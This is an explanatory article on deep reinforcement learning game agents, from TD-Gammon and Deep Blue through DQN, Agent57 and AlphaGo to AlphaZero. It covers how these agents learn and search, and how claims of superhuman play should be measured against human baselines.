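# Deep reinforcement learning agents that beat human players at video games, chess and Go, and how far they are understood

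## What is deep reinforcement learning, and what counts as beating human players?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and a neural network stores what it has learned. Engineers have used it to control robots and high-altitude balloons, but most people know it from games. In 2015 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, presented a program that learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and a successor soon overtook the leading chess programs. Nobody wrote down the rules by which these programs choose their moves, and their victories are not enough to work out those rules, since a win shows only that the moves were good enough against that opponent.

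### One move in a small game

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough that one move can illustrate most of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Suppose a program is playing crosses and it is the program's turn. It holds the top-left corner and the centre, and its opponent holds the top-middle square and the bottom-right corner.

The program is the *agent*. Everything outside it, including the opponent, is the *environment*. The arrangement of marks on the board is the *state*, and the five empty squares are the available *actions*. The agent's *policy* gives each action a probability. It might give 0.6 to the left-hand square of the middle row, 0.3 to the bottom-left corner, and split the remaining 0.1 among the other three squares. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes play as a loop in which the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation,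 and the agent uses that observation to update its internal state. In noughts and crosses the observation is the whole board. In poker the opponent's cards are hidden, so the agent has to build its state from what it has observed so far.

The *reward* is a number that arrives after each action. Let it be 1 for completing a line and 0 for everything else, draws and losses included. Taking the left-hand square of the middle row earns 0. But it threatens two lines at once, the opponent can block only one of them, and the agent wins on its next turn. *Value* captures what the immediate reward misses. Murphy defines it as the expected sum of rewards from a state onwards while the agent follows its policy π:

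V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, T is the last turn, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Many agents also *discount* rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every turn of delay. With γ = 0.9, the double threat is worth 0.9, and a slower route that wins one turn later is worth 0.81. Discounting favours quick wins, and it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

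The agent starts without knowing any of these values. One way to learn them is to keep a table with an entry for every state. Without discounting, each entry is simply an estimate of the chance of winning: 1 for positions already won, 0 for those lost or drawn, and 0.5 as a first guess for the rest. The agent then plays a great many games. Mostly it moves to the state with the highest entry, but now and then it tries something else, since otherwise it would never find out whether a better move exists. After an ordinary move it shifts the estimate for the earlier state s towards the estimate for the later state s′:

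V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

With a step size α of 0.1, the value of a position that leads straight to a win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. In a later game, the value of the position before it rises from 0.5 to 0.505, so credit for the win spreads backwards one position at a time. This method, called *temporal-difference learning*, is one answer to the problem of deciding which of many moves deserve credit for a result. The problem is serious in longer games. Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning at Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM that a learner typically goes through hundreds of actions before its score increases.

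### From a table to a network

Tic-tac-toe has nine squares with three possible contents each, which allows at most 19,683 boards, few enough for a table to hold easily. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states. No program could visit them all, let alone often enough to fill in reliable table entries, so it needs a way to apply what it learned in one position to similar ones, which a neural network provides.

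The backgammon program TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, is a convenient example because its network was tiny. In the version without built-in backgammon knowledge, 198 numbers described the position: how many checkers each side had on each point, how many were off the board, and whose turn it was. These numbers formed the input *layer*, which fed into a layer of 40 "hidden" units. Each unit multiplied every input by a *weight*, added up the products and squashed the total into the range from 0 to 1. If a unit had only two inputs, 1 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1, the total would be 1.5 and the squashed result about 0.82. An output layer processed the 40 results the same way and produced estimates for four outcomes, a normal or a double-stakes win for either side.

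A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the numbers its units compute for a particular input, so they change with every position. TD-Gammon's network had roughly 8,000 weights to cover backgammon's 10²⁰ states. Each weight therefore affects the evaluation of an enormous number of positions, and the network has no separate entries for individual positions to look up.

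During training, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the output, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This also changes its estimates for similar positions. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains how this sharing let the program rank moves well despite inaccurate estimates. The estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, far too much for master-level play, where candidate moves often differ by less. But the positions compared in any one turn were so similar that their errors were nearly equal and cancelled out.

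"Deep" refers to networks with many layers, which the computers of the time could hardly train. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of both neural networks and reinforcement learning, told Communications of the ACM that deep reinforcement learning was just a buzzword for the traditional method with deeper networks. That is a little dismissive, but deep reinforcement learning did develop from the traditional method.

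### Deep Blue and TD-Gammon

IBM also built Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, but it came from a different tradition. Deep Blue relied on *tree search*, which means it tried out sequences of moves and replies, scored the position at the end of each sequence, and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best option. The scores came from an evaluation function that people had written and tuned. Its designers set out to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and they added others to cover known weaknesses of chess computers. Deep Blue's 30 linked computers, each with 16 chess chips, examined an average of 200 million positions per second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit the victory to this parallel hardware, the complex evaluation function, a search that went deeper on selected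 lines, and a database of grandmaster games.

Brute force of this kind did not suit backgammon. The dice allow 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so every turn has several hundred possible continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A program could not look far ahead, so it had to judge positions well. Tesauro had already trained one network, Neurogammon, on recorded games by experts. TD-Gammon learned by *self-play* instead. The network scored every legal move for both sides, and the program played the highest-scoring one. The learning rule moved each estimate of the result towards the next estimate, and the last one towards the actual result. The network's weights started out random, so it played very badly at first, and games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting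 exposed checkers. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board played as well as Neurogammon.

The famous versions of TD-Gammon were not entirely self-taught. From version 1.0 onwards, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input. Version 2.0 also added a shallow search, two half-moves deep, so the full program played differently from the trained network alone. Tesauro also thought the dice had helped, because they forced the program into varied positions. In a game without chance, he thought, self-play might settle into a narrow set of positions and a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. He expected chess and Go programs to need some artificial source of randomness.

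### What "beating humans" can mean

Early versions of TD-Gammon narrowly lost to top human players and a later one won, all in short series where the dice matter a lot. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Version 3.0, which searched a little deeper, finished 6 points ahead of another top player over 20 games. Robertie thought that even version 2.1 would be the favourite against anyone in a long session, partly because it never tired. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, considered its judgement of positions far better than his own, but thought people still had an edge in some technical positions where they could calculate the right play.

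Claims about later agents need the same care, because the human players they are compared with differ widely in skill. A paid game tester is competent but may have practised a particular game only briefly. The average ranked player in an online league has played far more but is nowhere near the top. Professionals are stronger still, but they vary a great deal, and a regional champion may have little chance against the world's best. The world champion is the hardest to recruit, so usually plays only a handful of games. In games that keep a score, an agent can also be compared with the best score on record, which is the highest that many people have achieved over years of trying. An agent may comfortably beat the tester but fall well short of the record.

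The term *superhuman* is best kept for an agent that is stronger than the best human players under stated conditions. The conditions that matter are how long each side may think, how fast the agent may act, how many games they play, and whether the human has been able to study the agent beforehand.

For games between two players, the usual measure of strength is the *Elo* rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

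E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a program with a rating of 2800 and a grandmaster with 2600. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.32, and 1/1.32 gives 0.76. The program should collect about 76 points from 100 games, for instance through 52 wins and 48 draws. A lead of 400 points raises the expected score to 0.91.

How reliable a rating is depends on the games used to calculate it. Thousands of games between two programs are easy to run and give precise statistics, but Tesauro noted that the result is hard to translate into human terms. Matches against masters are easier to interpret, but they rarely include more than a few dozen games. Tesauro also assessed play with *rollouts*, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice to find out which move does best on average. An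 Elo rating is a single number, so it can hide a weakness that only an unusual opponent would expose.

### What it would mean to understand an agent

Robertie and Woolsey could judge TD-Gammon's moves without knowing how the network chose them. *Interpretability* is the study of what a trained network represents and how it computes its output. "Understanding" an agent can mean three different things.

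The most modest form of understanding is being able to predict what the agent will do. The useful test is whether a person or a simple rule can predict the agent's choice in unfamiliar positions, since running a copy of the agent gives perfect predictions but teaches us nothing. A chess coach can often predict a pupil's moves without knowing anything about the pupil's brain.

A more demanding aim is to identify which facts about the game the agent's activations represent. In an early step towards this, Tesauro examined the weights between the inputs and the hidden units and found orderly patterns across the game board, roughly like the features a programmer might have designed by hand. These patterns are suggestive, but recognising one does not show what part it played in any given move.

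The most demanding kind of understanding is explaining how the agent computes its choice. This was easier for TD-Gammon early in training. In its first few thousand games, the network learned a plain weighted sum of the inputs, which anyone can read term by term. An exposed checker always lowered the estimate by the same amount, and a given point on the board was always worth the same. With more training, the value of holding the 7 point came to depend on the other checkers. It was an asset early in the game and a liability once the rest had come home, so an explanation has to account for how the checkers interact. By contrast, Deep Blue's designers knew what each evaluation term meant, but no person could retrace its search through hundreds of millions of positions.

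An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what produced the decision. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose an onlooker says that the noughts-and-crosses agent took the left-hand square because it threatened two lines. We can test this by moving the agent's cross from the centre to the bottom-middle square, which removes the double threat. If the agent still picks the left-hand square with the same probability, the onlooker's explanation is probably wrong. The network may just give that square a high probability whenever there is a cross in the corner above it.

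Backgammon players faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. For about 30 years, experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", or leaving a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong point. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead, and after some tournament successes nearly everyone switched. The rollouts were good evidence that splitting is the better move, but they did not explain why the network rated it more highly. A grandmaster's reasons for liking the move might have nothing to do with the network's calculation. When a program adds search to its network, an explanation must also establish whether the move came from the network's first estimate or from a search that overruled it.

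## How did agents learn Atari games from the screen and pass the human scores?

The Atari agents that DeepMind presented in 2015 chose every action using only the trained network, without search. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained an agent called the *deep Q-network*, or DQN, on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The games ran in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The researchers trained a separate network for each game but kept the layout, learning rule and settings the same. The agent received the picture, the score, the number of lives left and the number of available joystick actions, but no information about what each action did.

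### From the screen to the joystick

An Atari game shows 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. DQN shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 brightness values, without colour. A single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving, so DQN takes the four most recent frames together as input. It chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats that action in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second.

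The stack of 28,224 numbers then enters the network. The first three layers are *convolutional*, which means each slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole picture. A filter that responds to a ball in one corner will therefore respond to it in any other corner. A layer of 512 units combines the results, and the output layer has one unit for each action, with 4 to 18 actions depending on the game.

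Each output estimates a *Q-value*. Unlike V(s), which rates a state, Q(s, a) rates one action in that state. It is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. To play, the program takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih and colleagues plotted these estimates during a rally in Pong, a simple form of table tennis. While the ball was some way off, the estimate for every action was about 0.7. As the ball came closer, the estimate for "up" stayed high and the one for "down" fell to −0.9, because an agent that moved down would have missed the ball and lost a point.

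### How the network learns its estimates

The learning rule, *Q-learning*, is the temporal-difference idea applied to actions. After each action the program computes a target from the reward r and the next state s′:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the ball has just broken a brick, the reward is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 5.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 5.95. If the network's estimate for the action it took was 5.2, the error is 0.75, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the estimate closer to 5.95. When the game is over, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward.

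The rule assumes the agent will take the best next action even if it does something else, so the agent can learn about good play while playing badly. The agent needs this ability because it starts by pressing buttons at random. The share of random actions falls steadily from 100% to 10% over the first million frames, then stays at 10% for the rest of training.

Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often been unstable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the network trains on long runs of almost the same example. A small change in the weights can also change the agent's behaviour, and with it the data it learns from. If the agent comes to prefer "left", it soon gets little experience of anything except the left-hand side. DQN addressed these problems with a *replay memory*, which stores the last million frames of experience, each with the action taken, the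 reward and what came next. For every update, the program draws 32 of these at random, which mixes old and new experience. The DQN team reported in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when they switched the memory off.

A second problem was that updates could also shift the targets. The update in the Breakout example raises the estimate of 5.2, but because the two positions look alike, it will probably raise the estimate of 5.0 as well. That raises the target, which raises the first estimate again. DQN therefore computes its targets with a *target network*, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for many updates before the program replaces it with a newer copy.

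DQN still had two weaknesses. Its training targets used the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which favours estimates that are too high. If two actions are both worth 5 and the network estimates them at 4.5 and 5.5, the target uses 5.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes how this overestimation can make the policy worse when it affects some states more than others. The second weakness was deliberate. Atari scores differ enormously in scale, so during training DQN set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This let the same settings work across games, but it meant DQN could not distinguish a 10-point prize from a 1,000-point one.

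### The results of 2015

To compare games with such different scores, Mnih and colleagues used what researchers now call the *human-normalised score*:

100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points on average, and the professional games tester used as the human reference earned 30.5. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, an agent with 16.1 points gets (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.4 / 28.8 = 50%.

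DQN trained on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of playing time. Later papers also count the frames it skipped, which brings the total to 200 million. It beat the best earlier learning programs in 43 of the 49 games. Mnih and colleagues set the threshold for human-level play at 75% of the tester's score, and DQN passed it in 29 games. The count is lower if the threshold is the tester's full score, which is presumably why David Silver, one of the team, claimed human level in only "almost half" of the games a year later (Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*). His chart runs from 2,539% in Video Pinball down to 0% in Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout, the agent found the best strategy known to players, digging a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

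Private Eye, Gravitar and Frostbite were also near the bottom, but Montezuma's Revenge shows most clearly what went wrong. The player explores an underground labyrinth and scores nothing until he has climbed down ladders, got past a rolling skull and reached a key. DQN explores by pressing random buttons. If reaching the key took one exact sequence of ten actions, each chosen from 18, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The true odds per step are much better because many routes lead to the key, but the journey also takes far more than ten steps. Until the agent first reaches the key, every target is a zero reward plus the network's own guesses, which gives the agent nothing to learn from.

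### What Agent57 added

Later agents kept DQN's basic design and improved on it, and average scores rose quickly, but averages can mislead. Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020), in DeepMind's own post on *Agent57*, give the example of two agents tested on twenty tasks. The first scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight, for a mean of 240%. The second scores 150% on every task, so it has a lower mean but can do all twenty, while the first can do only twelve. By 2019 the best agents were rather like the first one. R2D2, a descendant of DQN, beat the human tester in 52 of the 57 games in the standard set. MuZero, which adds tree search, beat him in 51 and had an even higher mean, but did no better than random play in Venture.

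The technical paper, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), *Agent57*, describes the first agent to pass the human baseline in all 57. Its answer to Montezuma's Revenge was to pay the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The weight β sets how much the novelty reward counts. That reward is the product of two numbers. The first comes from comparing the current situation with a memory of the current game, and it shrinks as the agent revisits the same places. The second is a multiplier between 1 and 5 that depends on how unfamiliar the situation is across all of training. If the first number is 0.5, the multiplier is 2 and β is 0.3, the agent receives 0.3 for entering a new room even though the game score has not changed. The comparison focuses on things the agent can influence. Otherwise, in the DeepMind post's example, an agent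 in a busy city could collect novelty rewards forever by standing still and watching the traffic.

Agent57 uses this reward and a *recurrent* network, both from an earlier DeepMind agent, Never Give Up. A recurrent network carries information from one moment to the next, while DQN's network received only the last four frames.

Novelty does not help much in Skiing, where the difficulty is the delayed reward. The player has to ski through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds, but the only reward comes at the bottom of the slope. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 1,000 decisions away shrinks to 0.004% of its size. With a factor of 0.9999, it keeps 90%. But when the researchers gave R2D2 that higher factor in every game, training became very unstable.

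Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies at once, each with its own β and discount factor, and a *meta-controller* picks one at the start of every game. The meta-controller is a bandit algorithm that mostly picks the policy with the best recent game scores and sometimes tries another in case it now does better. In Skiing it soon settled on a high discount factor. In Gravitar it began with policies that explored a lot and, as training went on, moved to ones that explored less and gave more weight to distant rewards.

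Another change was to estimate game reward and novelty reward with separate networks. In Surround, where two snakes try to trap each other, winning a round sends the player back to the start, so an agent rewarded for novelty has a reason not to win. Never Give Up had played about as badly as a random policy, but with separate networks the score was nearly perfect.

Agent57 passed the human tester in 51 games within the first 5 billion frames of training, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of play, although many copies of the game ran in parallel. Even then, Agent57 only narrowly beat the tester at Skiing, scoring −4,202.6 against −4,336.9. Random play scores −17,098.1, which gives Agent57 a normalised score of 101%. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the best average reached at any point in training.

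### How good was the human?

The tester in 2015 was a professional, but not a specialist in these games. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, without sound, pausing or saving. The average score from those rounds became the 100% mark. DeepMind wanted the human and the agent to play under the same conditions, and during the test they more or less did. But their preparation differed greatly, with two hours for the tester and 38 days for DQN. On the other hand, the tester already knew what ladders and skulls are.

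Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the human tester's score a beginner's baseline and propose using the human world record instead. They found records for 58 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that collects them. The record in Breakout is 864 points against the tester's 30.5, and in Montezuma's Revenge it is 1,219,200 against 4,753. On the usual scale, the median world record is about 4,400%, so an agent at 200% may still be far below the record.

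Toromanoff and colleagues then tested Rainbow-IQN, a strong agent of the time, on a new scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%. Its median score was 3.1%, and it beat the record in four games. Their rules were stricter than DeepMind's in one respect. DQN had played games that always respond identically to the same sequence of actions, so in principle an agent could memorise a winning sequence. To disrupt memorised sequences, Toromanoff and colleagues made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. They were more lenient about time, letting a game last as long as the agent stayed alive and kept scoring. Record holders often play for hours, and Rainbow-IQN would not have beaten any record under the five-minute limit used in 2015.

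Some of the failures came directly from the training method. In Bowling, a run of strikes earns one large reward, which clipping cuts to 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins over a few at a time. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappears whenever the level changes, and the agent kept collecting it until time ran out.

Agent57 appeared the following year. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues conceded that the tester's scores may underestimate what people can do, but defended them as a mark of "reasonable performance". *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames. The table compares some of them with the human scores that Toromanoff and colleagues collected. The percentages use the formula above, first with the tester's score as the human score and then with the record.

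| Game | Tester | Agent57 | World record | % of tester | % of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 252,890 | 251,916 | 3,654 | 100 |
| Assault | 742 | 49,198 | 8,647 | 10,668 | 585 |
| Asteroids | 47,389 | 105,058 | 10,506,650 | 224 | 1 |
| Bank Heist | 753 | 17,274 | 82,058 | 2,335 | 21 |
| Battle Zone | 37,188 | 868,541 | 801,000 | 2,532 | 108 |
| Berzerk | 2,630 | 31,565 | 1,057,940 | 1,274 | 3 |
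| Bowling | 161 | 240 | 300 | 158 | 78 |

Agent57 beat the human record in some games, but in Asteroids and Berzerk it scored only a small fraction of the record. Some records are also easier to beat than others. An agent may score nearly six times the record in Assault only because few people ever played that game seriously. In addition, a record comes from one exceptional game, whereas the agent's score is an average. Still, passing the human tester's score in all 57 games is much better evidence of breadth than of superhuman play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposed counting broken world records as the proper test of superhuman play, and *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) presented an agent built to break them.

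### Atari in 2025 and 2026

Since Agent57, much of the work has aimed to reduce the amount of play that agents need. "Human-level Atari 200x faster" (2022) introduced a successor called MEME, and the title refers to a 200-fold reduction in play. In Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored only 3,100 after a billion. After its full 90 billion frames, though, Agent57 scored far higher than MEME did within a billion.

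The usual test of fast learning, Atari 100k, is much harsher. It gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, according to *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026). That is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, roughly what the tester had for practice. Many of the agents that do well on this test build a *world model*, a network that predicts what the game will do next, so that they can practise on imagined play. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean score of 156.6% and a median of 71.3% for its own world-model agent. It lists two well-known rivals, DreamerV3 with a mean of 125% and a median of 49%, and DIAMOND with a mean of 146% and a median of 37%. All three medians are below 100%, so each agent scored below the tester in at least half of the games.

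A few easy games inflate the means. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as examples, and prefers the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. But the easy games differ between agents. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 75 points in Boxing, about six times the tester's 12, but only 17 in Breakout, or 53% on the human-normalised scale, and 4,880 in the tank game Battle Zone, or 7%.

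Sparse rewards are still a problem at this budget. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only for a complete crossing. The human tester made about 30 crossings. In the *DyMoDreamer* comparison, DIAMOND averaged 33 and DreamerV3 averaged zero. DyMoDreamer averaged 6.4, even with extra random exploration.

Other researchers still give agents the 38 days that DQN had. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) does this for ten difficult games and compares its agent with DreamerV3. The human baseline has hardly changed either. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes its reference scores from the human tester used in 2015. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), however, reserves the word "superhuman" for scores above the best human's, as Toromanoff and colleagues did.

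## How did agents beat the best players of Go and chess?

DQN and Agent57 choose each action directly from the network's output. The programs that beat the best players of Go and chess use a network inside a tree search. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a group of stones with no empty point next to it comes off the board. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 80. A search like Deep Blue's could not look far ahead with so many possible moves, and nobody had written a good formula for judging who was ahead.

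Between 2016 and 2020, DeepMind published papers on four game-playing programs, each of which needed less outside help than the one before. AlphaGo learned from human games, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. AlphaZero dropped most of the design that was specific to Go, and MuZero's search no longer needed the rules of the game.

### AlphaGo

The best earlier Go programs reached strong amateur level using *Monte Carlo tree search*. They judged positions with *playouts*, which are like Tesauro's rollouts but use quick, partly random moves instead of dice, and they ran more of them for the moves that had done well so far. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo added two kinds of network. A *policy network* gives every legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few of them. A *value network*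 estimates the result from the board position, so the search does not have to rely on playouts alone.

The policy network first learned to imitate strong players. It trained on about 28 million positions from their games on an online Go server, and learned to pick the move the player made 57% of the time. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the program made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

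The researchers trained the value network last. When they used every position from the human games, it memorised the results, because positions from the same game look alike and share one outcome. They therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself.

The improved copy guided the search less well than the imitator, so the finished program used the imitator. Silver and colleagues presume this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

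### How the search chooses a move

The search builds a tree of possible continuations and keeps three numbers for every move in it. P is the probability the policy network gives the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move. Q is the average of all the evaluations that followed it, here on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

Each pass through the tree, called a *simulation*, starts at the current position and takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

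Q + c × P × √(total N) / (1 + N)

Total N is the number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores less-visited moves. The program applies the same formula to the opponent's replies, from the opponent's point of view, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It evaluates that position, then goes back up the path, adding 1 to each N and including the new evaluation in each Q.

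Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has tried only two moves. Move A has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.6 and 10 visits. Move B has a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.1 and 1 visit. The network has spread the remaining probability thinly over hundreds of other moves. The visits total 11, and the square root of 11 is about 3.32.

- Move A: 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 3.32 / 11 = 0.77
- Move B: 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 3.32 / 2 = 0.80

The search tries B, although the network gave A six times the probability. If the new evaluation is 0.75, B's average rises to 0.65 and the next simulation tries B again. If it is 0.35, the average falls to 0.45 and the search returns to A. As visits add up, the search therefore depends less on the network's initial probabilities and more on the evaluations.

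When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest Q would be riskier, since a move with only a few visits can have a high average by luck.

### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and move 37

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, who held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. In October 2015 they played five formal games with an hour per player plus overtime, and AlphaGo won all five. They also played five faster informal games, with only three 30-second overtime periods per player, and Fan won two. Fan had chosen the time limits, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, but Fan was well below the world's best.

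Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much harder test. He played a stronger version of AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016 and lost 4–1, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. Each side had two hours per game, and AlphaGo ran on 48 of Google's TPUs, chips built for neural networks.

The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Commentators first took it for a mistake, since players usually consider the fifth line too high for such a move. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. Under the selection formula, a search can still reach such a move. A tiny P gives an untried move a tiny bonus, but the bonus grows with the total number of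 visits, so a long search can eventually try it. If the evaluations are then good, the search keeps returning to it. AlphaGo won the game, and many professionals came to admire the move, although one win cannot show that it was the best one available.

Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move, the 78th, which wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made its mistake on the next move, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87. So for several moves the program badly misjudged the position, and its search did not correct the error.

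### AlphaGo Zero removes the human games

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned only by playing itself. It dropped the random playouts and the hand-designed inputs, such as whether a move would save a group from a common capturing sequence. A single network received the recent board positions and produced the move probabilities p and the value v.

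Training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. On each turn it runs 1,600 simulations and converts the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. If move B gets 1,200 of the visits, its π is 0.75.
2. At the end of the game, it stores every position together with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. It adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
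4. The updated network guides the searches in later games.

The third step reduces a single number, the *loss*:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. If the network gave a value of 0.4 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second term, summed over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1, but the search ended with 400 visits to A and 1,200 to B. The second term is then 1.85, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network gave A 0.25 and B 0.75. The third term discourages large weights, θ. Its c is a different constant from the one in the selection formula.

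The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network learns to copy the search, and a better network makes the next search stronger. Training also uses the result of each game, because training on search probabilities alone could reinforce the network's mistakes.

Tesauro suspected in the 1990s that self-play in a game without dice would need artificial randomness, and AlphaGo Zero uses some. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks each move with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it, so it does not always play the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. The search can still reject a bad move whose probability the noise has raised.

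After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match, running on 4 TPUs while the older version ran on 48. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

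Learning without human games was only one of the differences between AlphaGo Zero and the program it beat 100–0, and most of the improvement evidently did not depend on discarding human knowledge. Silver and colleagues tested the old and new network designs on the same set of games. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about another 600. AlphaGo Master shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning method but started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs. It was rated 4,858, which is 1,119 points above the program that beat Lee and only 327 below AlphaGo Zero.

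In a more direct comparison, researchers trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero also learned many sophisticated ideas before it learned *ladders*, long zigzag captures that beginners are taught in their first lessons.

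### AlphaZero uses one method for three games

AlphaGo Zero still used some special features of Go. A Go position is equivalent after the board is rotated or reflected, so the program could turn each training position into eight. That does not work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed this trick and used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. They adjusted only the amount of noise, based on the usual number of legal moves in each game.

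AlphaZero also allowed for draws and simplified the training loop. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of its games against the current best. AlphaZero kept updating one network and always used the latest version. Each game still needed a separately trained network, and people still supplied the rules and a way to encode the board. *Learning to Play* (2026) nevertheless credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

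In training, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours and the leading shogi program, Elmo, in less than two. It played its training games on 5,000 TPUs at once, so the hours are a poor measure of how much experience it needed. In Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, but DeepMind did not give it the much longer training that had produced AlphaGo Zero's strongest version.

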